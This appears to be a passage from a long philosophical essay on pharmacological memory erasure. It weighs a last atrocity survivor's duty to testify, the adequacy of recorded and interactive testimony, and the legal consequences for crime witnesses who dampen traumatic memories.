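One objection is that the burden would fall on somebody who has already suffered a terrible wrong. The Council noticed this unfairness but did not pursue it. Unfairness alone does not always cancel a duty. If a lifeguard is asleep and a child is drowning in shallow water, a passer-by has to wade in, even though it is unfair that he must. But he only gets his trousers wet, and he can complain to the lifeguard afterwards. The old woman would lose sleep and damage her health, and the people most to blame are dead. If anyone can ask something of her, they should at least take on as much of the burden as they can, by paying for her care,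 coming to her house and letting her stop when she wants to.

Nakazawa, Tachibana and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuroethics of Memory’s Social Value*, reject the demand that survivors keep traumatic memories for society's sake. They describe "Person C", who has PTSD and is the only surviving witness of a massacre in a twentieth-century war. C's memory is proof that the victims existed and that someone killed them. Nakazawa and colleagues accept that the memory is valuable to society, but argue that making C give up treatment to preserve it would sacrifice C for everyone else. They say this would violate Kant's principle that people must not treat one another merely as means, because society would be treating C as "a mere storage device".

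They take the same view when a particular person needs the memory. A murder witness with PTSD may have the last memory of the victim, which the victim's family treasures. Nakazawa and colleagues still think that nobody may require the witness to keep it, because the memory directly causes the witness's illness, whereas the family's well-being depends on it only by accident. They go further and say that people own their memories much as they own their ideas, so they may alter them even if they are not ill. (They make an exception for people who want to forget their own wrongdoing.)

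They therefore consider keeping a socially valuable memory supererogatory. Their example is a firefighter who feels sad whenever he recalls the fires he has fought. He isn't ill, and he could dampen the memories, but he keeps them in detail so that he can teach the public about fire safety. He deserves praise for this, but he would have done nothing wrong by forgetting.

Nakazawa and colleagues are right that nobody may compel C, and the Council agrees. But people can have duties that nobody may enforce, even about things they own, such as the only manuscript of a dead friend's novel. So Nakazawa and colleagues haven't shown that keeping the memory, or at least passing it on, is supererogatory. Telling C that she has a duty also doesn't treat her as a storage device, as long as her suffering is given full weight and she can refuse. The firefighter is a poor guide to her case because other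 firefighters remember many fires.

This is harder for them because they also say it would be immoral to use technology to erase the collective memory of a past war, since that memory belongs to humanity. If C has told nobody about the massacre, her treatment could erase the collective memory of one part of the war. They could answer that a government that makes its citizens forget interferes with other people's minds, whereas C changes only her own. This is a good reason to leave the decision to her, but it doesn't show that she has no duty to speak before she forgets.

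### Whether the community needs her memory

Another objection is that the town can remember the massacre whether or not the old woman does. Bublitz and Dresler, who share Kolber's belief in a freedom of memory, make this argument against the Council, which they think confuses two kinds of remembering. An individual who remembers an event relives something she experienced, while a community remembers it by honouring the dead and trying to learn from what happened, which doesn't require anyone to relive it. If communities needed first-hand memories, they would forget every event when the last witness died, and they don't. Erasing one person's memory therefore need not damage the collective memory. Bublitz and Dresler also deny that a community has a claim on people's memories merely because it can use them.

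Nicolaou and Mecacci draw a stronger conclusion from a similar argument. A society can meet its responsibility to remember through museums, archives and prevention programmes, so in their view it would be "unwarranted and unnecessary" to think that an individual has a moral obligation to share her story, though she deserves praise if she does. Bublitz and Dresler say, more cautiously, that witnesses to atrocities may have a moral duty to testify, but think the decision should be left to the witnesses.

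Their caution is justified. Museums can keep teaching people about an atrocity after the last witness has died only because somebody found out about it earlier. The town keeps the old woman's story if she tells it before she dies, but if she takes an erasing drug before telling anyone, the town may never learn what happened on the train. The police files may list the passengers, but they won't show who shared her bread or who sang to the children. The objection therefore works well for a survivor who has already spoken, but much less well for one who has not.

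The Council might reply that the town would lose something even then, because no archive can preserve her ability to relive the journey. That is true, but the town will lose this in a few years anyway, when she dies. A duty to delay the loss for as long as possible would be odd, because it would give her a reason to look after her heart for the sake of the town's memory.

### The right to be known

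Lackey (2022), in *Epistemic Reparations and the Right to Be Known*, asks what a community owes a survivor, rather than what the survivor owes the community. She begins with Lucas Baba Sikwepere, whom a police officer shot and blinded in apartheid South Africa. He told the country's truth commission that being unable to tell his story had been making him sick, and that telling it felt like getting his sight back. Telling it would not have helped him if nobody had been listening.

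A 1997 United Nations report recognised a "right to know", under which victims, their families and whole peoples are entitled to the truth about gross violations of human rights. States have the matching duties, such as preserving archives. Lackey points out that a state with complete video footage could fulfil this right without speaking to a single victim. She therefore argues that victims also have a right to be known, which gives other people a duty to seek out their stories, listen to them and commit them to memory.

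On this view, the neighbour is wrong about who owes the duty to whom. He should have knocked on the old woman's door years ago and asked whether she wanted to talk. If she didn't, he should have left her alone. Lackey says victims can waive this right when they prefer privacy.

Nobody can listen to every victim of every injustice. Lackey replies that the duty to know victims is mostly imperfect, like the duty to give to charity, which leaves people free to decide whom they help and how much. Each person has to listen to some victims, and people together have to do everything they can to make sure that no victim of an atrocity goes unknown. She thinks there may be a few things everyone ought to know about, such as the Holocaust.

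Björkholm and Mosquera (2026), in *The right to be known*, think this leaves too much unclear. They argue that, on some interpretations, the right would overburden listeners and victims alike, both through what they would have to learn or tell and through the emotional strain. They propose that the right and the duty belong primarily to groups. If so, a group of survivors could presumably make itself known through the members who want to speak, and the others could stay silent without depriving the group of anything. Lackey (2026), in *The Right to Be Known*, has since defended such a right at book length, for entire peoples as well as for individuals whose stories others have erased or distorted.

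One of Lackey's examples shows how listeners can fail a survivor. The writer Zora Neale Hurston interviewed Cudjo Lewis, also called Kossola, who was then believed to be the last survivor of the slave ships' Atlantic crossing. He was overjoyed that somebody had come to ask about him. He wanted to tell someone who he was, so that one day a person in Africa might hear his name and say, "Yeah, I know Kossula." Hurston finished her book about him in 1931, but no publisher released it until 2018. Until then, hardly anyone could read the story he had remembered and told.

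Making listeners responsible removes much of the unfairness in the Council's position, but it does not free the old woman from every duty. The others on the train were victims too. If the dead can have a right to be known, she can waive her own right but not theirs. Lackey says people should come to know a victim through someone close to her, who after her death might be a relative, a friend or a member of her community. For a family that died together on the train, the only such person left may be the old woman, who sat next to them as a girl.

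### When a duty remains

Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, hold that people may decide for themselves whether to modify their memories, as long as they do not harm themselves or others in certain ways and have no prima facie duty to retain a particular memory. Most survivors of most atrocities probably have no such duty, because enough others remember and are willing to speak. The person most likely to have one is the only remaining survivor of an atrocity who has not yet told anyone about it.

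Even the survivor has this duty only if somebody needs what she knows and she can talk about the journey without becoming seriously ill. A grandson who wants to find out whether his grandmother was alone when she died has a much better claim than a town that wants a speaker for its November ceremony. The town's claim is weaker still if it hasn't asked her in eighty years. If an hour with the grandson would bring back months of panic, she may refuse to see him, and he has no right to blame her.

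Where these conditions hold, she has a pro tanto duty to tell someone what she remembers before she erases it. This is much less than the neighbour asked for. It doesn't require her to keep the memory for life, and it gives her no reason to refuse a drug that would only blunt it, particularly if she would find it easier to talk afterwards. If she spends two afternoons telling the town's archivist about the people on the train and then takes the erasing drug, nobody in the town has much to complain about, unless a living person who remembers can give them something that the archivist's notes cannot.

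## Whether a recording can take the rememberer's place

Suppose that before taking the erasing drug, the old woman spends three days telling the town's archivist, on video, everything she remembers about the train, the camp and the people who died there. She also gives him her papers, including letters her mother wrote before the deportation. Then she takes the drug and sleeps through the night for the first time in years. A month later a man whose grandmother was on the train comes to see her, and she can't tell him anything.

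He can still watch the video. Whether he has lost much by coming late depends on what he wanted from her.

### Archives and the last survivors

The woman was eight in 1942, so she is about 92 now. Every community that relies on Holocaust survivors will soon have to manage without them. The Claims Conference (2026), which negotiates compensation for them, estimates that 196,600 Jewish survivors are alive, down from 220,000 a year earlier. Their median age is 87. According to PBS's *70% of Holocaust survivors will pass away in the next 10 years*, the organisation projected in 2025 that nearly half would die within six years and 90 percent within fifteen. The Jewish Virtual Library puts the number expected to be alive in 2040 at 21,300.

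Of the Holocaust survivors still alive, 97 percent were born in 1928 or later, so hardly any were adults during the war. Anyone who wants to know how a father decided whether to hide his family already has to rely on what adults of the time wrote down or recorded.

The USC Shoah Foundation, which Steven Spielberg set up in 1994, has nearly 60,000 video testimonies from survivors and other witnesses. Its interviewers usually took people through their lives in order, before, during and after the war. The older Fortunoff Video Archive at Yale University has more than 4,400 testimonies, and its interviewers ask as little as they can so that the survivor decides what to talk about. The Foundation's method makes accounts easier to compare, while Yale's is more likely to bring out things an interviewer would not have thought to ask about.

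### Keeping the facts

A recording preserves facts better than a memory does. Erler (2022), in *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, reviews studies of how well people remember hearing momentous news. Two and a half years after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people's accounts of how they had heard about it scored an average of 2.95 out of 7 when compared with the accounts they gave soon after the explosion. Results for memories of the September 11 attacks were more encouraging, with about 70 percent accuracy after three years. Erler adds that people generally remember the gist of an experience better than its details.

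The video stops the woman's account from changing any further, but it preserves any errors she had picked up over the previous eighty years. Her mother's letters are valuable partly because they were written at the time. If the archivist had filmed the woman in 1950, that video would probably be a better source on the details than her memory is today.

The archive that Israel Lichtenstein helped to hide in the Warsaw Ghetto is a severe test of whether records can preserve facts without the people who made them. Its makers called it Oyneg Shabes, or Sabbath Pleasure, because they met on Saturday afternoons. According to De Jong, they collected everything from official documents to sweet wrappers, along with many diaries and eyewitness accounts. The Germans murdered most of the archive's makers, but historians still use the parts that were dug up after the war.

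### Questions that nobody asked in time

Suppose a woman records her testimony with an archivist and then has the memories erased. Later, a man wants to know whether his grandmother was alone when she died. If the archivist didn't ask about his grandmother and the woman didn't mention her, he can no longer learn the answer from the recording or from the woman.

Museums have tried to reduce this problem with interactive testimony, which lets visitors question a recorded survivor. The recordings are videos, though the press often called them holograms, a mistake Papier (2023) explains in *An Interactive Biography of the Survivor or a Survivor’s Hologram?* The USC Shoah Foundation has recorded more than 50 such interviews in nine languages.

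*New Dimensions in Testimony* (Traum, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes the making of an early interactive recording of Pinchas Gutter, whose parents and twin sister the Nazis murdered at Majdanek. The team gathered questions from historians, museum educators and people who had heard him speak. They recorded his answers, let people talk to the recordings, and used the new questions that came up to plan more filming. They prepared prompts for more than 2,000 separate contributions, including several versions of some stories.

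A visitor asks a question into a microphone, and software turns it into text. A second program, trained on pairs of questions and answers, predicts which words are likely to appear in a suitable answer, ranks Gutter's recordings by how well they match that prediction, and plays the best match. If no recording matches well, it plays a clip in which Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question or changes the subject.

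The recordings contained a suitable answer to 95 percent of visitors' questions, and the software found an appropriate one a little over two-thirds of the time. Better software can find more of the recorded answers, but it can't answer the 5 percent of questions for which nothing suitable was recorded. The 95 percent figure is also high largely because visitors ask many of the same questions, such as "What did you eat in the camps?" Kolb, Maiolo and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Visual Modality on Conversations with Interactive Digital Testimonies*, note that one sample of 1,667 questions to Gutter's recordings contained only 426 different ones, and that annotators working for the project, rather than the visitors, judged whether an answer fitted. The grandson's question would come up once, and only the woman could have answered it.

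Interactive testimonies deliberately contain only what the survivor said, so the software cannot invent facts about the Holocaust. But it cannot follow up an answer or refer back to what a visitor said a minute earlier. Some of the people Kolb and colleagues studied simplified their questions to suit the software, and a student in the earlier trial said that he or his classmates had tried to be less specific. A language model could easily compose a reply to the grandson in the woman's voice, but it would have no more information about his grandmother's death than the archive has. The reply would be a guess, and it would be cruel if he believed it.

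Before she takes the drug, the town can find the descendants of the people on the train, ask what they want to know, and pass on the questions she is willing to hear. Some questions will still come too late. A historian might find a photograph next year with a face nobody can name. Since she is 92, erasure takes away only a few years in which she could have answered. A survivor of a recent massacre who erased her memory at 25 might leave sixty years of questions unanswered, so a recording is a much poorer substitute in her case.

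### Lies, edits and synthetic images

If someone cuts the video so that the woman seems to praise the police who put her on the train, the archivist can refute this by showing the whole interview. But if she made a bitter joke and viewers take it literally, only she could have explained what she meant, and after the drug she too can only guess.

Even well-meaning people edit testimony. *Holocaust education in transition from live to virtual survivor testimony* (2022), which draws on interviews with survivors and museum staff, examines whether museums can or should edit it for teaching. Traum and colleagues tried to keep Gutter's answers whole, including the long pauses while he gathered his thoughts. They joined the clips with visible dissolves, although they could in theory have animated his face and posture to hide the joins. A less scrupulous team could have chosen differently, and a survivor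 who still remembers is well placed to notice when a cut has changed the meaning of her story.

A harder problem is that a video alone can't show that it is authentic. In January 2026 German memorials and archives published an open letter, Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), about AI-generated pictures of the camps, such as crying children behind barbed wire or prisoners meeting their liberators. Some people post them for advertising revenue, and others to blur who the victims and perpetrators were. According to CBS News (2026), Iris Groschek, a historian who works at memorial sites in Hamburg, said that the first examples appeared in the spring of 2025 and that by the end of the year a new one was appearing every minute on some websites. The Auschwitz museum has also condemned pictures of victims who never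 existed, which its deputy spokesman thinks could encourage Holocaust denial, according to JNS's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims*.

The letter's signatories say that users increasingly doubt authentic documents as well. This is their own observation, made without measurements, but it is plausible. One of Kolb and colleagues' participants, who had only heard a survivor's voice, said that somebody could call the recording "fake" and that video would be more credible. Video will lose some of that advantage as people get used to convincing synthetic video.

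A woman standing in a classroom is much harder to dismiss as computer-generated than a video of her. But her presence proves only that she is real, not that her account is true. Binjamin Wilkomirski was a real person whose memoir of surviving the Holocaust was false. Viewers of the video need to know both that she said these things and that they are true. The archivist can confirm that she said them, because he filmed her and kept the original file. So can the woman, if the drug leaves her memory of the interview intact. To check whether they are true, people can compare her account with her mother's letters, the police files and the camp lists. Axios' *The world now has fewer than 200,000 Holocaust survivors* (2026) reports that the genealogy company Ancestry has finished indexing more than eight million records from such lists, so a sceptic can do some of the checking at home.

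A recording can take the rememberer's place only if trustworthy people look after the archive. If nobody trusts the archivist, a survivor who can answer a hostile question from memory is worth far more than her video.

### Moving an audience

People often say that nothing compares with hearing a survivor in person. Richardson interviewed 14 young people in Britain and surveyed 44, and found that they experienced it as "concrete, connecting and current". She did not study a group who watched a film instead, so her findings don't show how much would be lost with a recording.

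Traum and colleagues report a comparison between 28 students who met a living survivor and 25 who questioned Gutter's recordings. Of those who used the recordings, 72 percent felt they could connect with the survivor's story, against 57 percent of those who met a survivor. But everyone who met a survivor said the survivor kept their attention, compared with 80 percent of those who used the recordings. The groups were small and heard different people's stories, and Kolb and colleagues criticize the comparison for lacking a statistical test and giving little detail about its method.

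*Learning Historical Thinking With Oral History Interviews* (Bertram, Wagner and Trautwein, 2017) reports a much better experiment, though not about the Holocaust. About 900 students in 30 German school classes took part. Some classes met people who had opposed the East German regime, some watched them on video, and some read a transcript. Five control classes had ordinary history lessons on a different topic. The same visiting teacher taught all the classes that used the interviews.

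The University of Tübingen's *Oral history in history lessons* (2017) found that students who met a witness were more interested and thought they had learned more than students in the video and transcript classes. But they scored lower on two measures of achievement and higher on only one. In particular, they were less aware that a witness has only one point of view and that historians have to question what she says. The study attributes this to an "aura of authenticity" that made it hard for students to step back and be critical when they had just met someone who was there.

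A class that watches the old woman's video will therefore probably be less engaged than one that meets her, but may understand her testimony better. A community that wants to remember truthfully needs some engagement and some understanding. Video also keeps much that a transcript loses. One viewer of the survivor Abba Naor's recorded testimony noticed him stroking the edge of his chair as he spoke, and took it as a sign of how hard he found it to talk.

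A recording that answers questions can fail in a way an ordinary film can't, because it creates an illusion of conversation that can break. When the software played the wrong answer, many of Kolb and colleagues' participants were frustrated or disappointed, and one laughed and then wondered whether laughing was all right.

### Respect for the dead

The woman's testimony was also her way of insisting that the people on the train mattered. Forgetting them doesn't undo this, just as a man who apologises to his brother and later develops dementia has still apologised. Readers thought the colonel didn't care because he couldn't remember his soldier's name, but the woman's forgetting doesn't show that she didn't care, since she first made sure that the names were preserved.

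But the video only preserves something she did. On each new anniversary somebody has to act again, for example by reading the names or playing the recording to an audience. She can still light a candle for the friends she doesn't remember, but she can no longer grieve for them, and the archive can't preserve her grief as it does her knowledge. Losing that grief is a real loss, but it is hard to see how anyone else could claim a right to it.

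### Living truthfully after forgetting

Forgetting might also make her own life less truthful, in two ways that Erler distinguishes. She might lose what he calls "clear-eyedness", accurate beliefs about her own circumstances and past, or she might give other people a false idea of who she is, even by accident. If the drug left her thinking that she had spent the war on a farm, she wouldn't understand why she has no cousins, and she would mislead her neighbours by sincerely telling them about the farm.

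Erler thinks truthfulness gives people a reason to keep their memories, but that an illness such as PTSD can outweigh it. He also thinks erasing a memory can be permissible even when keeping it would be better. In one of his examples, a young scientist gives a humiliating talk at a conference. Remembering it may lead the scientist to work harder and achieve more, but Erler would not say that he acts wrongly if he erases it once and settles for a calmer, less impressive life. Erler is stricter when forgetting endangers others. A man who erases his memories of unprotected sex before looking for a serious partner may wrong her by putting her health at risk, even if he does not mean to deceive her.

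A less drastic drug might remove only the woman's episodic memory, her recollection of the journey as she lived it, and leave her semantic memory, her knowledge that it happened. She would know she had been on the train the way she knows where she was born. Erler expects this to be less painful, though he says researchers would need to confirm it. He also doubts that more complete forgetting would last. People who knew they had erased something would become curious, and friends, photographs and documents would keep reminding them. They would have to fight a "lifelong battle against remembrance" to stay ignorant.

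Most people can be reassured that a friend could remind them what happened, but a sole survivor who had told nobody would have no such friend. By making the video before erasing the memory, she has given herself a way to find out. She can honestly tell the grandson that she was there, that she no longer remembers it, and that the archive has the account she gave when she still remembered.

Relearning the facts still won't restore everything she has lost. Erler imagines a woman who erases her memory of vicious bullying and later finds it harder to connect with her daughter, who is also being bullied by other children. In the same way, the old woman could tell a refugee child that she had once been taken from her home, but she could no longer say that she remembers how it felt.

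### What is left for people to do

By making the video, the last survivor fulfils her duty to tell someone what she knows before she erases her memories, as long as she has had a fair chance to hear the descendants' questions. The video can't fulfil a duty to keep answering new questions, because that requires a person who remembers. Such a duty would be very weak for a woman of 92 who has slept badly for most of her life. It would be stronger for a young, healthy survivor whose memories are merely unpleasant and whom the families of the dead are still asking for help.

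Most of the remaining work also requires people, but they don't have to remember the train. The town's residents have to keep the original file safe, check it against the other evidence, object when a website distorts it, and show it to children who have never heard of the forty. If the video sits unwatched in the archive, the residents have failed in their duty, and the woman could not have been expected to keep her nightmares to make up for their neglect.

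## Eyewitness memory, drug treatment and evidence in court

The policemen who put the forty on the train are dead, so the old woman's memories cannot send them to prison. By contrast, a witness's memory of last night's crime may help the police catch a man before he attacks someone else. The people he might attack need the witness to remember, and their need is far more urgent than a town's need for a speaker at a ceremony.

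### The bystander and the victim

Kolber imagines a bystander who is the only person to see a serial rapist's face as the rapist runs from his latest victim's home. The memory upsets the bystander, but Kolber believes virtually everyone would agree that the bystander ought to keep it if it will help convict the rapist and protect other women from him.

It is hard to disagree, because nobody else saw the attacker's face, the next attack may be days away, and the bystander will probably recover without a drug. He also needs to keep the memory only until the police and the court have finished with it.

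Suppose a rape victim is the only person who saw her attacker's face. Kolber thinks we might still expect her to delay taking a drug like propranolol for an hour or so while a police artist draws it. He is much less sure that she should have to wait more than six hours, because by then the drug may no longer work.

If a woman is attacked at midnight and reaches a hospital at two, a sketch artist who arrives at half past two and works for an hour will finish by half past three, leaving her more than two hours to take the pill. If no artist can come until nine, she will miss the treatment by waiting, and if the drug worked, that could mean years of illness. *Another Look at the Legal and Ethical Consequences of Pharmacological Memory Dampening* (Chandler, Mogyoros and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey in which 34 percent of women who had been forcibly raped had suffered from PTSD at some time.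 That is more than three times Gazzaniga's rough figure for psychiatric problems after trauma in general, so she has a much better reason than most people to want a preventive pill.

The choice may not be this hard. A drug that interferes with consolidation weakens the lasting memory over several hours, so she could perhaps take the pill at two and still describe the man well at three. Nobody seems to have tested this with crime victims. Besides, the trials of propranolol give little reason to think that it prevents PTSD, so a woman who refused it today to help produce a good sketch would probably lose nothing. She would face a real dilemma only if a more effective drug had the same time limit.

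Treatment through reconsolidation has no such limit, and she could start it once the artist had gone. But a trial may be two years away, which is a long time to live with nightmares for a court's convenience. The bystander would have the same complaint if he became as ill as she did. The two cases differ mainly in how much each person is likely to suffer.

### Whether forgetting makes everyone less safe

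Lavazza argues that a victim who erases her memory instead of pressing charges harms other people, although she seems to be acting only on her own mind. He compares her to someone who fails to stop a fleeing rapist. If every victim did the same, more offenders would stay free, and people deterred only by fear of punishment might start committing crimes.

The victim would also have to live in this more dangerous society. Lavazza uses this point to answer the objection that asking her to keep the memory treats her as a mere means to other people's welfare. Keeping the memory protects her as well as others, and she could not exercise her autonomy if a future attacker killed her.

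The comparison with the fleeing rapist does not help Lavazza, because nobody thinks a woman who has just been raped has to chase her attacker. Lavazza's appeal to her own safety is also weak in most cases, because her safety depends on what thousands of other victims do and her own decision hardly changes it. The appeal is much stronger if the attacker knows where she lives, but then she has a self-interested reason to describe him, regardless of what she owes to others.

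Lavazza's prediction should also be weighed against the fact that most rape victims already do not go to the police. Chandler and colleagues cite research that puts the share of rapes reported to the police at less than half, and in some studies at only 5 or 6 percent. Many women who do report wait for years. If a woman was never going to report, her taking a pill would not deprive the police of testimony. If the pill made the memory easier to talk about, it might even lead some women to report.

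Pitman, who ran the first propranolol trial, agrees that the drug could threaten prosecutions, but he said in Harvard Magazine's *Cushioning Hard Memories* (2004) that "medical concerns trump legal concerns." He asked whether anyone would withhold morphine, which can also affect memory, from a mugging victim with broken bones. Kolber similarly argues that doctors do not ordinarily limit a patient's treatment to help the police.

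This is a good argument for treating a woman who already has PTSD. It is weaker for a preventive pill. The mugging victim is certainly hurt and needs relief at once, but the rape victim may never develop PTSD and could probably wait an hour without harm. Hospitals already manage a similar conflict. A woman who arrives after a rape can let a nurse take swabs before she washes, or refuse. Ottawa's sexual assault protocol, which Chandler and colleagues cite, allows 72 hours for collecting such evidence. Staff could offer to record a description on the same terms.

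### Obstruction of justice

In the United States a court can order a witness to say what she remembers. Otherwise she generally has no legal duty to report a crime, though many states require bystanders to report certain crimes. Massachusetts, for example, requires people at the scene of a rape, murder or armed robbery to report it as soon as they reasonably can, unless doing so would put them in danger. Such laws do not oblige anyone to keep remembering the crime.

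The law of obstruction comes closer to creating a duty to remember. A federal statute punishes anyone who "corruptly" obstructs the administration of justice or tries to. In 1892 a court in Maine held that getting a witness drunk to keep him from testifying was obstruction. Kolber reasons that a rapist who forced his victim to swallow a memory drug before the trial could be guilty on the same principle.

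His harder case is a robbery victim who takes a powerful drug shortly before the trial. The victim knows this will ruin his testimony and regrets it, but he cannot bear the memory any longer. He does not want to obstruct justice, but under some decisions he might still be convicted of it. In *United States v. Neiswender* (1979), a swindler offered to sell a defence lawyer an acquittal, falsely claiming to control a juror. He argued that he had never meant to affect the trial. The court upheld his conviction because the crime required only that he know his fraud would probably obstruct justice if it succeeded.

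Other courts require a corrupt motive, which the robbery victim lacks, and he could also argue that the treatment was medically necessary. Kolber thinks a prosecutor probably wouldn't charge someone who took the drug in good faith. Lavazza therefore overstates the danger when he writes that a doctor who gave propranolol to a rape victim would risk such a charge. The timing also protects the doctor, because the federal statute applies to proceedings that have already begun, and six hours after a rape the police may not have a suspect.

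The law has better reason to be strict with people who erase someone else's memory. Kolber (2008) discusses a real case in which a pathologist talked bluntly about a patient over an operating-theatre intercom without checking that she was unconscious. She heard him, and the anaesthetist then gave her a drug that erased the memory. He seems to have meant it kindly, but he also removed some of the evidence she could have used against him.

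Civil courts have a milder sanction. If one side destroys evidence, the court may presume that the evidence would have hurt that side's case. Suppose the woman whose car was hit by the van erases her memory of the crash and then sues the van's owner. The owner's lawyer could ask the jury to assume that the memory would have hurt her case.

She could also lose money by keeping the memory. An injured person must take reasonable steps to limit her losses, and courts have applied this rule even to Jehovah's Witnesses who refused surgery on religious grounds. The owner could argue that she should have taken the drug and that he need not pay for distress it would have prevented. Most courts do not reduce compensation when people leave emotional injuries untreated, but Kolber expects they may become less lenient as treatments improve. Unless courts or legislatures decide which choice is reasonable,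 a victim could face criticism whether she takes the drug or refuses it.

### Rules for patients and prescribers

Kolber opposes broad restrictions on memory drugs, but suggests three narrow ones. Legislatures could extend obstruction laws to cover memories that society needs for justice or safety. They could require doctors to ask certain questions before prescribing. They might also require doctors to notify the authorities when a patient wants to dampen or erase a memory and doing so may endanger someone's life.

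Requiring doctors to ask questions is the best of these ideas, because it is easy to do and leaves the decision with the patient. A doctor could ask the patient whether she has told anyone what she saw, and offer to have someone record her account before she takes the drug. Chandler and colleagues consider whether doctors must also discuss the legal consequences of treatment, and recommend that professional guidelines cover such matters. Patients would want to know that a defence lawyer may ask them about the drug.

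A new offence is harder to defend because it would threaten victims of crime with prosecution for how they coped. It might be justified for a witness who erases a memory after a court has told her when she must testify, but hardly for a woman being treated in an emergency department.

The duty to notify has a precedent in *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But that rule concerns dangerous patients, and a rape victim is not one. If she expects the doctor to call the police, she may stay away from the hospital, and the police would then have neither her memory nor the evidence from swabs. Kolber wrote in a Nature essay, described in Gizmodo's *Why we need memory altering drugs*, that thoughtful regulation might be appropriate some day but that too much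 worry now could hold up research.

### Cross-examining someone who has forgotten

A video could fulfil the last survivor's duty to tell someone what she knew. A criminal court needs more than a recording, because it may imprison a defendant based on a witness's testimony, and the defendant is entitled to challenge the witness.

American courts generally exclude statements made outside court, with many exceptions. Kolber mentions one for recorded recollections, which applies when a witness once knew something, recorded it accurately while it was fresh, and can no longer remember it well enough to testify fully. The accused also has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use an absent witness's formal statement to the police unless she is unavailable and the accused has already had a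 chance to cross-examine her. If the police have no suspect when they take her statement, there is no accused who can cross-examine her then.

A woman who had erased her memory of an attack could still come to court. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), an attacker had fractured the skull of John Foster, a prison counsellor. In hospital Foster named a prisoner, James Owens, as his attacker and picked out his photograph. By the time of the trial he remembered doing this, but not seeing who hit him. The Supreme Court held that Owens had been able to confront Foster, because Foster was in court to answer questions, however little he could say. A prosecutor could try the same argument for the woman. But a witness normally needs personal knowledge of what she testifies about, and Kolber thinks that thorough erasure, unlike a foggy memory, might disqualify her.

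Even if a court accepts her statement, it is a poor substitute for her memory. An innocent man's lawyer will want to ask how bright the street lamp was, whether she had seen his client's picture in a newspaper, and how long she hesitated before choosing him. If she can't remember, the lawyer can tell the jury so, but he can't discover any detail that would have cleared his client, such as a scar or an accent that his client doesn't have. An officer who records her statement should therefore ask how she knows what she knows and what she is unsure of, as well as what the man looked like.

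Other evidence can sometimes make up for what a witness cannot remember. A robber may appear on a security camera or still have the stolen watch. Chandler and colleagues argue that such evidence is less likely to help in cases of sexual assault. Often only two people were present and they disagree about whether the woman consented, which DNA cannot settle. Kolber's example is unusual because the police do not know who the rapist is. If the accused is the woman's former husband, the police do not need a sketch to identify him, and the case may depend on small details of what each of them said and did.

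A witness who can wait a few months for treatment may be able to give evidence first. Kolber notes that an American court can order a witness to testify before the trial in exceptional circumstances, although not within six hours. In England and Wales, people who report rape can now have their cross-examination recorded well before a Crown Court trial. A woman could answer the defence's questions on video and start a memory-altering treatment the next day.

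### Hypnosis and therapy before trial

Courts have long had to deal with witnesses whose memories may have been altered. In the 1970s, American police often had witnesses hypnotised in the hope that they would recall more. Hypnosis can produce false details along with true ones and make people more confident of both. Many state courts therefore refused to hear anything a witness had recalled only after hypnosis, but some let witnesses repeat what they had said before being hypnotised.

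*Rock v. Arkansas* (1987) concerned Vickie Rock, who was accused of killing her husband. After hypnosis she remembered that her finger had not been on the trigger and that the gun had gone off when he grabbed her arm. An expert found that the gun could fire without anyone pulling the trigger. The trial judge would not let her tell the jury what she had remembered through hypnosis. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a state may not automatically exclude such testimony when it comes from the accused. It did not decide the question for other witnesses.

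These courts restricted what people could say in evidence but left them free to undergo hypnosis. A similar approach would suit memory drugs, which in one way pose less danger to the accused than hypnosis does. A drug that weakens a memory mainly removes details, and a witness who cannot remember a face is less of a threat to an innocent defendant than one who confidently remembers the wrong face. As with hypnosis, a recording made before the treatment would let a jury compare the witness's earlier account with her testimony.

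English prosecutors have had the same worry about ordinary therapy. According to Conventus Law, earlier guidance barred victims from discussing the details of their case with a therapist, because this might damage their evidence. Some may have put off treatment until after the trial. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's current guidance, *Pre-Trial Therapy* (2022), victims' health and wellbeing should always determine whether and when they have therapy. Police and prosecutors should have no part in the decision beyond telling victims that therapy is available. The guidance also tells therapists that they need not delay treatment because of an investigation.

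This is a significant concession from prosecutors, who rely on victims' memories more than anyone. It probably extends to reconsolidation treatment, which consists largely of recounting the event. The CPS might take a different view of a drug that left a victim unable to testify.

Fear of what happens to therapy records can still keep people from treatment. Campaigners argued in End Violence Against Women's *New CPS guidance will block rape victims from therapy* (2022), published the same day as the guidance, that the new rules would make it easier for prosecutors to obtain therapy notes, which others could use to discredit women in court. The CPS replies that it is a "damaging misconception" that trials regularly involve disclosing such notes. Patients in the propranolol trials read aloud a written account of their worst moments, and a defence lawyer would want to compare that account with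 a police statement. A woman who knew this might decline the treatment even though no rule prevented her from having it.

### How well frightened witnesses remember

The case for keeping a memory as evidence depends partly on how accurate the memory was to begin with. Jennifer Thompson, a real-life counterpart to the victim in Kolber's second case, was a student when she was raped in her apartment in 1984. She identified Ronald Cotton as the attacker, and her memory helped to convict him. He spent ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him, as The Justice Gap recounts.

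Researchers can't stage a rape to test a victim's memory, but the US military puts some of its personnel through frightening interrogations as training. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, tested how well trainees could later recognise their interrogators. Nearly seven in ten of those under high stress made a mistaken identification, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource*. Trainees who were certain were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

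Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013), in *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, extended the research to 861 navy and marine personnel in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. Each spent about half an hour alone with an interrogator, who could slap them, punch them in the stomach or slam them against a wall if they did not seem to comply. They had to look him in the eye throughout. About a day and a half later, the researchers asked them to find him among nine photographs, none of which showed him. The instructions warned that he might not be there.

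An hour after the interrogation, a researcher visited 85 of the trainees in their cells, showed them a photograph of another man and, while they looked at it, asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket. In some conditions, more than half of those who saw a misleading photograph later identified the wrong man. Another group answered written questions that implied false details, such as a request to describe the telephone in the interrogation room. This misinformation also distorted memories of details such as glasses and weapons.

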